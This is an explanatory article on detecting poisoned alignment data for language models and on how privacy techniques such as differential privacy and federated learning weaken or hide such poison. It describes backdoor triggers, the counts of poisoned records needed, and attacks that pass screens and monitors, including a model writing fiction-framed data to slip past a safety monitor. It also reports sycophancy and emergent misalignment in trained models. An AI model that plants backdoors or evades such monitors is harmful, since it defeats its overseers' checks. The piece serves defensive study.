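# Privacy Guarantees and the Detection of Poisoned Alignment Data

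## Alignment data, poisoning and the privacy techniques in question

Alignment training is the stage of development that turns a large language model from a system that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, gives useful answers and declines harmful requests. The model learns this from examples that people write or judge. Some examples contain information their authors would rather keep private, such as a medical question or a political opinion. Others may come from an attacker who wants the model to misbehave. Privacy techniques protect the private information, while inspecting the data helps find the attacker's examples. The two conflict because inspection works best when somebody can read everything. However, some privacy techniques work by limiting how much any one example can change the model, which also limits the effect of each example an attacker adds.

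### Three kinds of alignment data

A demonstration is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. A refusal is a demonstration whose answer declines the request. A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate answers and a record of which one someone preferred. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical order for using these data, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT. The model first learns to imitate demonstrations. A second model, the reward model, then learns from preference pairs which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

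Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, write each DPO record as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. A dishonest annotator can corrupt a record by swapping y_w and y_l, which reverses the judgement without changing any of the text.

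OLMo 2, an open model whose makers publish its full training mixture, gives an idea of scale. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, put its demonstration stage at 939,000 samples and its preference stage at 378,000. (They use "alignment data" loosely, for any targeted collection that steers a model, mathematics included. The sense that matters here is narrower: data that trains a model to be helpful and safe.)

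Paid annotators supply much of this material. Users also supply some, often without thinking of their chats and clicks as training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Those chats can include health and biometric information and uploaded files. The policies often omit essential details, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this data is used in alignment training. There is more direct evidence that users' preferences are used. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI explains that an April 2025 model update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, and that this and other changes may together have made the model flatter its users. If ordinary clicks can change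 how a model behaves, dishonest clicks presumably can too.

### What is private about it

Researchers disagree about which part of a record needs protecting. Jiang and colleagues hold that the prompt and candidate answers are usually public or machine-written, and that the sensitive part is the annotator's choice between the answers. In one dataset that OpenAI used, the prompts are public Reddit posts, a model writes the summaries, and the annotator only chooses between them. A preference on a politically charged prompt can still expose a person's beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work.

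Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, study a starker case, using answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics including religion, gender equality and democracy. They fine-tuned a language model on the average answers of different regions, then took the role of an attacker trying to infer which region a given record came from. The attack succeeded with high probability, even though the survey contains no names. The model only has to predict ratings on a scale, so the task is a borderline case of alignment.

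*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the risk more broadly, to include prompts, responses, labels and context derived from users. That seems right for chatbot data. Someone who asks about a diagnosis, or pastes in a contract before a lawsuit, has put the sensitive information in the prompt, and hiding which answer they preferred does little to protect them. Whether protecting the label is enough therefore depends on where the records came from.

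Companies also have a commercial reason to keep alignment data secret. Barbero and colleagues treat it as a competitive asset and show that it can be extracted from open models. They gave OLMo 2 only the formatting marker that opens a user's turn, let it generate text, and searched the real training set for the closest match in meaning. One generated arithmetic question matched a training sample almost exactly, apart from the wrong answer options. A conventional string comparison scored that match at about 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorised text. The researchers estimate that such comparisons undercount what an attacker can extract by a factor of at least ten. The attack requires control over the formatting markers, which developers of closed models do not normally give to users.

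### Poison, triggers and backdoors

An attacker poisons a dataset by inserting or altering records to change what the model learns. The attacker could be an annotator, a user with many accounts, a data vendor, or one of several organisations that train a model together.

Suppose an attacker slips 50 demonstrations into a set of 10,000. Each of the 50 prompts contains the phrase "marmalade Tuesday", and each answer is a pancake recipe, whatever the question. After training, the model still answers "Lisbon" when asked for the capital of Portugal, but it gives a pancake recipe when the same question ends with "marmalade Tuesday". The 50 demonstrations are poisoned records, the phrase is the *trigger*, and the behaviour that appears only with the trigger is a *backdoor*. To measure the damage, a tester adds the phrase to 200 new prompts and counts the recipes. If 180 answers are recipes, the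 *attack success rate* is 90%. A careful tester also runs the 200 prompts without the phrase, because a backdoor is meant to leave the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. A real attacker would replace the recipe with something harmful, such as compliance with dangerous requests.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers such as long text templates, whole topics, cues that carry over between languages, and numerical vectors that correspond to no word. A defender who searches for odd phrases will miss most of these.

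Poisoned data can also work without a trigger. Li and colleagues describe *safety alignment drift*, in which a model starts to accept harmful requests, or refuse harmless ones, in general. The attack success rate is then the share of ordinary test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Drift can also happen without an attack. In Li and colleagues' experiments on language models, fine-tuning on benign data was enough to damage safety behaviour. A falling refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

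### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy*, or DP, is a guarantee about a randomised procedure, in this case the whole process that turns a dataset into a model. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and run the same procedure M on each. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

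One unit of data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The usual way to get this guarantee for a neural network is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on the model during training and adds random noise.

Let O be the set of models that have the pancake backdoor, and suppose that training without the attacker's record produces such a model one time in a thousand. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, adding one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 0.00273. With ε = 8, the multiplier is about 2,981 and the bound exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a backdoor. Values that large are common. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census, with ε = 19.61, which corresponds to a multiplier of more than 300 million. The noise may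 still have an effect when the bound exceeds 1, but measuring it requires experiments.

The inequality still holds when D and D′ are swapped, so it also limits how well someone who sees only the output of training can tell whether a given record was used. No further analysis of that output can get around this limit, a property called *post-processing*. The limit protects the privacy of people whose records are in the data, but it may also help a poisoner avoid detection.

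The formula means little until someone chooses the *privacy unit*, which may be a single record or everything that one contributor supplied. If the 50 pancake demonstrations came from one account, they count as one change under a contributor-level guarantee and 50 changes under a record-level one, and the guarantee weakens as the number of changes grows (*group privacy*). The same issue affects the survey respondents in Qi and colleagues' work. The guarantee there covers a single label, so a respondent whose answers affect n records gets n·ε under the two methods that add noise to labels. The dataset was built from 94 questions, so at ε = 0.5 per label, somebody who answered all of them would get ε = 47, which offers no meaningful protection.

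Forms of DP also differ in who adds the noise. Under *central DP*, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise during training or before releasing anything. Under *local DP*, each contributor adds noise to their own data before sending it, for instance on a phone or laptop, so nobody else holds the true values. According to OpenDP's *The Local Model*, adding noise this early makes the combined results less accurate.

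*Label DP* is a narrower guarantee that protects only the labels. Its definition compares two datasets that contain the same text and differ in one label. For a preference pair, Jiang and colleagues compare (x, y_w, y_l) with (x, y_l, y_w), which reverses the preference. Label DP is central if the developer randomises the label and local if the annotator does. Qi and colleagues try adding noise while they condense many survey answers into one label, just after that step, and during training with DP-SGD. Label DP limits what an attacker can do by flipping a preference, but not what an attacker can do by writing new prompts and answers, because the guarantee doesn't cover the text.

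### Federated learning and secure aggregation

In *federated learning*, contributors keep their data and train the model on it themselves. A server sends each contributor the current model, and each returns an update (the proposed change to the model's parameters). The server combines the updates and repeats the process. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes federations of 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, from federations of up to ten billion phones and other devices.

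An update can still leak information about the records used to compute it. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server obtain the sum of the updates without access to any individual update.

### Four places to look for poison

A defender can start by inspecting the raw records. One person judging a pair a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 800 working days to get through the OLMo 2 preference data, so in practice automatic filters screen the records and people check what the filters flag. Vassilev and colleagues call such filtering data sanitization. It relies on poisoned records looking different from honest ones, and it works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. An attacker who uses fewer records is harder to catch but risks a weaker effect.

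Poisoned text that looks innocent may still be detectable by its effect on training. One early method for spam filters tested each record in turn and discarded it if adding it to the training data lowered accuracy. Another, for image classifiers, groups records by the internal activity they cause in the network and looks for a cluster that does not belong. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods of the second kind failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned records had correct labels.

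In a federation, the server can examine each contributor's update. It can use *robust aggregation* rules to drop or down-weight outliers, for example by taking the median of the updates instead of their average. Malicious updates can still be hard to catch, because a contributor can fabricate one without using any data. Avent and colleagues cite experiments on classifiers in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices got a backdoor past the server's anomaly detectors, using updates that looked much like honest ones.

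Finally, defenders can examine the finished model. They can test it on awkward prompts, try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for inputs that reliably change its output, or train a second model to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. Most of these tools come from work on image classifiers with a fixed trigger, such as a white square in one corner, and may not transfer to a language model whose trigger is a topic.

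The table shows what the party running the training can see. "Open" means it can inspect the item, "closed" means it cannot, and "blurred" means it sees a noisy version.

| Technique | Raw records | Each record's effect on training | Each contributor's update | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | Open to the trusted party | Open to the trusted party before the noise goes in | Open before the noise goes in, if there are updates | Blurred |
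| Local DP | Blurred | Blurred | Blurred | Blurred |
| Label DP | Text open; label blurred if the annotator adds the noise | Blurred where it depends on a noisy label | Depends on who adds the noise | Blurred as to labels only |
| Federated learning alone | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Closed | Closed | Closed; only the sum is visible | Open |

People tend to get the first row wrong. A developer can read every record and still produce a model with a strong central DP guarantee, because the guarantee concerns what the developer releases. Federated learning is nearly the reverse case. It adds no noise, yet Avent and colleagues point out that sanitization does not work there directly, because it needs the contributors' data or similar data. Contributors could run the filters themselves, but a contributor who is also the attacker has no reason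 to.

A survey by Avent and colleagues calls differential privacy (DP) both a strong and a weak defence against poisoning. It is strong because it holds whatever the attacker is trying to achieve, and weak because it needs noise and an attacker who controls only a small part of the data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) also credits DP training with some resistance to poisoning, but adds that attackers can use DP to conceal data they manipulated before the private aggregation step. It also warns that secure aggregation makes it impossible to screen incoming updates. Both surveys predate InstructGPT and draw on classifiers, recommender systems and federated learning rather than alignment data.

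For each technique, we need to ask whether it weakens the poison, so that the same 50 records give the attacker a lower success rate, and whether it hides the poison, so that a defender who would have found those records no longer can.

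## How much poison is needed, and how often it is found when the data can be read

Diluting poisoned examples with clean data usually does not prevent a backdoor, even when the poisoned share becomes very small. Fifty pancake demonstrations make up 0.5% of a set of 10,000, but would make up only 0.005% of a set of a million.

### Backdoors need a roughly fixed number of records

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Bigger models got more clean text, and the largest got over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low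 probability. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that models process) for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

These models were only learning to continue text, so none of this involved alignment data. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the safety fine-tuning of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training sets contained harmless instructions, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned records that taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned records and barely changed when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 records. One model, trained on a set of 1,000 records of which 100 were poisoned,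 complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and behaved normally on all the test requests without it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern, although it needed more poisoned records.

The researchers searched for a simple formula that fits the Llama results. With n records in total, β of them poisoned, they arrived at

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

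Putting numbers into it gives:

| Poisoned records | 1,000 records in total | 100,000 records in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

The success rate stays the same if 0.86^β × ln n does. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 records multiplies ln n by 5/3, which the attacker can offset with three or four more poisoned records. The formula summarizes these runs and is not a general law. For instance, it can't give a success rate above 86%, but the attack exceeded that on at least one model. The researchers also warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

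The number of poisoned records needed depends on how the model is trained. In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, as a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour. Between 50 and 90 poisoned records were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. But changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, moved the number needed from 20 to 90. Private training also changes those steps, so these counts may not apply to it.

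The order of the data also matters. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean records afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. For the language-switching backdoor, 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly by pairing German questions with English answers, so a defender would need to know most of what the attacker had planted before writing them.

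Further training on general, clean data can hide a problem from tests without removing it. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code, which tends to make models misbehave far outside programming, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions when the system prompt resembled the insecure-code data.

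### Preference data and changes without a trigger

The best-known figure for preference data is much higher. In a 2023 study of preference poisoning, Rando and Tramèr looked for a universal backdoor, whose trigger makes a model comply with any kind of harmful request. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that poison failed to produce one when it made up less than about 5% of the preference data. In a set the size of OLMo 2's, 5% would be 18,900 pairs. One plausible reason the figure is higher is that the poison has to distort the reward model first and, through it, the language model.

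DPO has no reward model, so that explanation would not apply to it. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Fu and others that covered several preference-learning methods, including DPO, and found backdoor attacks feasible. They note that neither this benchmark nor Rando and Tramèr's study examined the effect of changing the mix of clean and poisoned data. The 5% threshold might therefore be a fixed number of records that happened to equal 5% of one dataset, so it would be unwise to treat it as a safety margin for a larger one.

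Poison without a trigger seems to follow a different rule. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)* reports experiments with 6,000 records, some correct and some deliberately wrong, in varying proportions. Broad misalignment appeared only once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the records were bad. (An internal feature associated with the misbehaviour became active at 5%, while the evaluations still showed nothing, which suggests that looking inside a model can give earlier warning than questioning it.)

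In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found that success depends on the share of records poisoned, using a subtler attack that makes a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the count alone did not decide success.

A possible explanation is that clean records rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counteract a backdoor, whereas every clean record in which the model behaves normally counteracts a general change in behaviour. If so, an attacker with a few dozen accounts poses a serious threat of backdoors but a much smaller threat of general drift.

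### What screening the records finds

Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues tried two ordinary screens on a standard backdoor dataset with a strange word as its trigger. One screen compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. The other uses a language model as a judge, which reads 1,000 records, lists suspicious themes and then removes every record that matches them. Both screens caught 100% of the poisoned records. On clean data, the word screen wrongly flagged 3.6% of records and the judge 7.8%.

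Even small false alarm rates like these produce many false alarms across a full dataset. At 7.8%, the judge would flag about 73,000 clean records among OLMo 2's 939,000 demonstrations. If the set also contained 250 poisoned records and the judge caught them all, roughly one flagged record in 294 would be poison. At a minute per record, one person would need 153 working days to review the flagged records. Discarding them all would take far less work, but it would remove about 8% of the data, probably including a disproportionate share of honest users' unusual requests.

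Screens work much better when the defender knows what to look for. One test dataset consists of harmless-looking facts that together lead a model to adopt the persona of Hitler. Given a description of the attack, the judge caught every poisoned record with a false alarm rate of 0.07%. On another dataset, about Israeli dishes, the word screen caught nothing even when tuned to the attack, while the informed judge again caught everything. In a third test, the judge also had the codebook for the attack's hidden messages, and it removed all 1,035 encoded records and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. Real defenders have no codebook, so these results are best read as an upper limit.

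All of these tests used prompts with a single answer. Preference pairs are probably harder to screen, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers adds no strange words. A judge can only notice that the worse answer was chosen, and honest annotators also choose answers that other people consider worse.

### Comparing the model before and after training

A defender who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can look for the poison's effect without reading any data. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model. Some produced a fixed reply or steered answers towards a topic, and one made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers then compared several methods for identifying what the fine-tuning had changed.

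Their most successful method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, extracts the main directions of change, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. A word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. This is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word they were looking for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it among unfamiliar candidates.

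They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. By comparing against these controls, they found that two apparent backdoor detections were effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

An earlier method, Watch the Weights, uses similar directions to monitor prompts once the model is in use. According to a summary by Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped 100% of triggered requests in the best case, with false alarms below 1%. The test models included some that Rando and Tramèr had trained on poisoned preferences. This is encouraging for preference data, where screening individual records looks difficult.

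Every method in the comparison failed against some form of evasion. Some changes to the fine-tuning hid a backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity on ordinary text, and other changes hid it from methods that compare weights. These evasions require control over the training procedure or the finished weights, which an annotator who only submits records does not have. The results are therefore somewhat less worrying for poisoned alignment data than for models downloaded from a stranger.

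### Poison that passes inspection

The screens that caught every record of the standard backdoor failed almost completely against Phantom Transfer. For this attack, Draganov and colleagues instructed a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while writing short answers to everyday prompts. They then removed every answer with a visible connection to the target. The remaining answers looked like training data for a concise assistant, but models trained on them began to name the target as their favourite.

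Across four targets, the word screen and the judge caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned records. They also flag 3.6% and 7.8% of clean records, respectively, so they did little better than chance. Telling the judge about the attack barely helped, as GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of tests after the researchers removed a random tenth of the poisoned data, and in 66% after a fully informed judge filtered it. When another model paraphrased every answer, the figure fell only to 44%.

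Methods that look for unusual clusters in numerical representations of the records did no better. Screening with a classifier trained on real examples of the poison for the same four targets stopped the attack only for Stalin.

In the main experiments that produced these failures, every record was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The version with a trigger used a set that was half poison. An attacker would need to be the main supplier of the data, which is conceivable for a vendor of machine-written demonstrations but not for a handful of dishonest users. The attack also changed the models' stated preferences rather than whether they refused harmful requests, and the researchers did not formally test human reviewers.

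Questioning the finished model worked better than reading the data. A judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned model without a trigger, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean control model. The judge did substantially worse on the poisoned model with a trigger.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a screen closer to those in commercial use. Working at Anthropic, they had a Claude model write training data intended to slip past a monitor resembling the company's own and still leave a small research model misaligned. Claude had unlimited access to the monitor and, with enough attempts, succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since outsiders would not normally have such access, and Anthropic describes the monitor as one of several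 defences. Still, bad behaviour in fiction is difficult to screen out, because users legitimately ask for stories about villains, and a screen strict enough to remove them all would remove a good deal of useful data.

Clarke and colleagues found that defenders can also miss poisoned data when they test it by training on it separately. A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but each prompt included the name Michael. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists made without the name or the German instruction, the trained model responded in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

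They explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned records, the task (continuing a list) always appears together with the trigger (the name), so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the explanation that requires the smaller change, which here is the task. Clean records show the same task without German and rule that explanation out, leaving the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean records, the fraction of the planted behaviour that appears in response to the trigger is

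$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while a represents the resistance to attributing the behaviour to the task and c the resistance to attributing it to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean records (q = 1) raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The regression cannot explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned records without any clean data.

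The effect also appeared with misaligned behaviour, though more weakly. The poisoned records showed an assistant gaming the criteria of small tasks under a system prompt that asked it to. Models trained only on these records gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, up from 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the 970 records were clean answers to similar tasks. These models had a rate of only 4.5% under a normal system prompt, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

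Alignment datasets already contain this kind of contrast, because refusals and harmless answers have the same format as the poisoned records. In the safety experiments by Souly and colleagues, every poisoned record had a counterpart without the trigger that contained a refusal, which may have helped the model learn the backdoor. A defender who trains a test model on one contributor's records alone could therefore find no backdoor, then create one by merging those records into the main dataset. Testing records one at a time would not help either, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German backdoor.

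### Which kinds of poison privacy could hide

Privacy can only weaken detection that would have worked without it. It therefore does the most harm with backdoors that use strange triggers or openly harmful answers, because simple screens catch these almost completely when the data can be read. These attacks also need only tens or hundreds of records. If the defender can no longer read the data, a small group of contributors could succeed with poison that a word count would have exposed.

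Losing the ability to read the records matters much less for an attack like Phantom Transfer, because reading them did so little to detect it. Not knowing where the data came from hurts the defender more. An attack that requires a large share of the dataset is easier to prevent by limiting how much any one supplier can contribute, but this limit is harder to enforce when the system hides contributors' identities.

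Diluted poison falls in between. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested this, and it would require access to everyone's text, because contributors who each clean their own records cannot see which features are found only in their own.

Comparing models before and after training doesn't require reading the training data, so it is still possible when the data stay on contributors' devices. But it requires accurate weights, and the noise added in private training could obscure the traces of a backdoor.

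## How far a differential privacy guarantee limits the effect of poisoned records

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, one poisoned record can raise the chance of a backdoor from 0.001 to at most 0.0027. But most attackers would add more than one, and the limit loosens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows.

In this example, a developer collects alignment data from 1,000 contributors, 50 records each. Five contributors are attackers, and all 250 of their records are poisoned (250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues). Without the poisoned records, the trained model would have the attackers' backdoor with probability 0.001. Everyone trusts the developer, who holds the raw records and trains with central DP.

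### From one poisoned record to many

The definition of DP compares two datasets that differ in one unit. To get from the clean dataset to the poisoned one, imagine changing the records one at a time. Nobody trains on the datasets in between, but the guarantee applies to each neighbouring pair of them. Let p_i be the probability that training produces the backdoor after i changes. Then

$$p_i \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{i-1} + \delta$$

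Two changes give p₂ ≤ e^(2ε) p₀ + (1 + e^ε) δ, because the second step multiplies the δ left over from the first. After k changes,

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0 + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and p₀ = 0.001, the group privacy bound is 0.02 for three poisoned records, 0.15 for five and 0.40 for six. For seven it is 1.10, which gives no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The attackers in the example have 250 records, so the bound doesn't limit their effect.

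The guarantee gives little extra protection against a backdoor that clean training would almost never produce, because the number of records covered grows only with the logarithm of 1/p₀, where p₀ is the probability that clean training produces the backdoor. Even at p₀ = one in a billion, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits anything at 21 records. With a realistic δ of 0.00001, the δ term alone exceeds 1 at 13 records, however small p₀ is.

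The developer could choose a smaller ε instead. To keep the bound below 0.5 for 250 records with δ = 0, ε must be below ln(500)/250, or about 0.025. With δ = 0.00001, the limit falls to about 0.023. Developers who train neural networks privately often use values hundreds of times larger, because the noise needed for such a small ε would ruin most models.

The bound covers the worst case over every algorithm with the same ε and δ. A particular algorithm may be much harder to poison, so the bound does not show that seven poisoned records are enough to attack it. Once the bound passes 1, the privacy guarantee cannot establish any protection, and any that remains has to come from how the algorithm works.

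### A limit on the attacker's expected cost

Backdoors are either present or absent in this example, but many attacks succeed by degrees. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended the argument to such attacks. They assign each possible model a cost, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. It could be the error between the model's predictions and the attacker's preferred ones. J is the average cost over the randomness of training. If the cost is never negative and the attacker changes k records, then with δ = 0

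$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(\text{clean})$$

The proof again changes one record at a time. The average of a non-negative cost equals the area under the curve that gives, for each value a, the probability that the cost exceeds a. DP limits the factor by which changing one record can lower each of those probabilities, so the same limit applies to the area. An attacker who wants to cut the average cost by a factor of τ must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records. A tenfold cut takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and at least 3 at ε = 1.

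How useful the bound is depends on how the cost is defined. If the cost is 1 when the backdoor is missing and 0 when it is present, the bound for six records at ε = 1 guarantees only that the attack fails at least 0.25% of the time. Ma and colleagues also prove a version for costs that are never positive, J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) J(clean). With a cost of −1 when the backdoor is present and 0 otherwise, this gives the earlier limit of 0.40 on the chance of success. This second bound is far more useful because DP is better at keeping unlikely events unlikely than at ensuring that an attack often fails.

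When δ is above zero, the proof also needs an upper limit on the size of the cost. The guarantee is weaker too, because the bound on the average cost reaches zero after enough records are changed. With δ = 0, no finite number of poisoned records can reduce a positive average cost to zero.

The theorem also leaves open whether private training is a better defence than ordinary training. Oprea and Jagielski (2021) point out in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that both sides of the inequality describe a privately trained model. Such a model could change little under attack because the noise had already made it inaccurate. The paper reports a test on simple classifiers (logistic regression) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, with five training records replaced by mislabelled copies of a target digit. Error on that digit was measured against a clean, non-private model.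 At ε = 1, the error rose about 17 times as much (median) for the poisoned private model as for the poisoned non-private one. That figure includes the damage from the privacy noise, which would also affect anyone relying on the classifier.

Ma and colleagues tested how close real attacks come to the bound, again with small regression models rather than language models. On a synthetic dataset of 317 points, changing 10 points had little effect, but the effect grew steadily as they changed more. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, with ε = 1, they changed 100 records (6.3%) and pushed the model towards rating a poor wine highly. The bound is useless for 100 changed records because e^(−100) is practically zero, but their attacks never did as well as the theory allowed. Private training may protect better than the theorem shows, or their attacks may have been weak. The gap between the attacks and the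 bound narrowed as they weakened the privacy guarantee.

### Counting contributors instead of records

The 250 poisoned records come from five people. If the developer's guarantee covers everything that one contributor supplies, with the same ε = 1, the attack counts as five changes instead of 250, and the bound falls to about 0.15. The bound would be the same if each attacker supplied 5,000 records.

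A record-level guarantee becomes much weaker when it is converted to cover a contributor with many records. A record-level ε of 1 amounts to a contributor-level ε of 50 for someone with 50 records, so reaching a contributor-level ε of 1 this way would require a record-level ε of 0.02. It is usually better to limit each contributor's combined influence directly. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a federated method in which the server shortens any user's update longer than a limit S to that length, adds the updates together, and adds random noise in proportion to S. Even if an attacker multiplies a malicious update by 50 before sending it, the server cuts it back to at most S. This method reduces accuracy because the server also shortens large, useful updates from honest contributors, and the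 noise has to hide a whole person's data instead of one record.

A common rule sets δ slightly below one divided by the number of units, so δ is larger when the units are contributors, because there are far fewer contributors than records. Xie and colleagues use roughly 1/N^1.1 for N users in some of their experiments. For 1,000 contributors that is 0.0005, which raises the bound for five attackers from 0.15 to 0.19.

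Attackers can undo most of this protection with fake accounts. Two extra accounts raise the number of changes to seven, which pushes the bound above 1. If the attackers spread their 250 records over 250 accounts, the contributor-level guarantee is no better than the record-level one. The theorems of Xie and colleagues assume a known limit on the number of malicious users. Contracts and bank details make that assumption reasonable for paid annotators, but it is much harder to defend for thumbs-up clicks from free chatbot accounts. The protection a contributor-level guarantee offers therefore depends on how well the developer checks who is behind each account.

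The unit of privacy can also be smaller than a record. Under label DP, which Jiang and colleagues use, k is the number of swapped preferences, and the bound does not apply if an attacker writes even one new prompt.

### Tighter figures for Gaussian noise

These bounds are weak partly because they summarise a training method with two numbers, ε and δ. The same method satisfies many such pairs, and the smallest δ that works for each ε forms a curve called the *privacy profile*. Group privacy as derived above uses only one point on this curve. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole curve to get stronger guarantees against poisoning.

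*Gaussian DP* is the easiest case to calculate. Imagine someone who sees only the output of training and has to guess whether the dataset was D or D′. Training satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if that task is at least as hard as deciding, from a single number, whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. Changing k units moves the centres kμ apart. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bound becomes

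$$p_k \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) + k\mu\right)$$

Gaussian noise that just satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 has μ of about 0.268. In the running example, with p₀ = 0.001, this gives:

| Units changed | Bound from ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 alone | Bound for Gaussian noise meeting the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.406 | 0.069 |
| 7 | No limit | 0.112 |
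| 12 | No limit | 0.550 |

The five attackers now have at most a 4% chance of success under the contributor-level guarantee, and they need 12 accounts instead of 7 before that bound exceeds 50%. The developer gets this improvement by calculating the bound more carefully, without adding noise.

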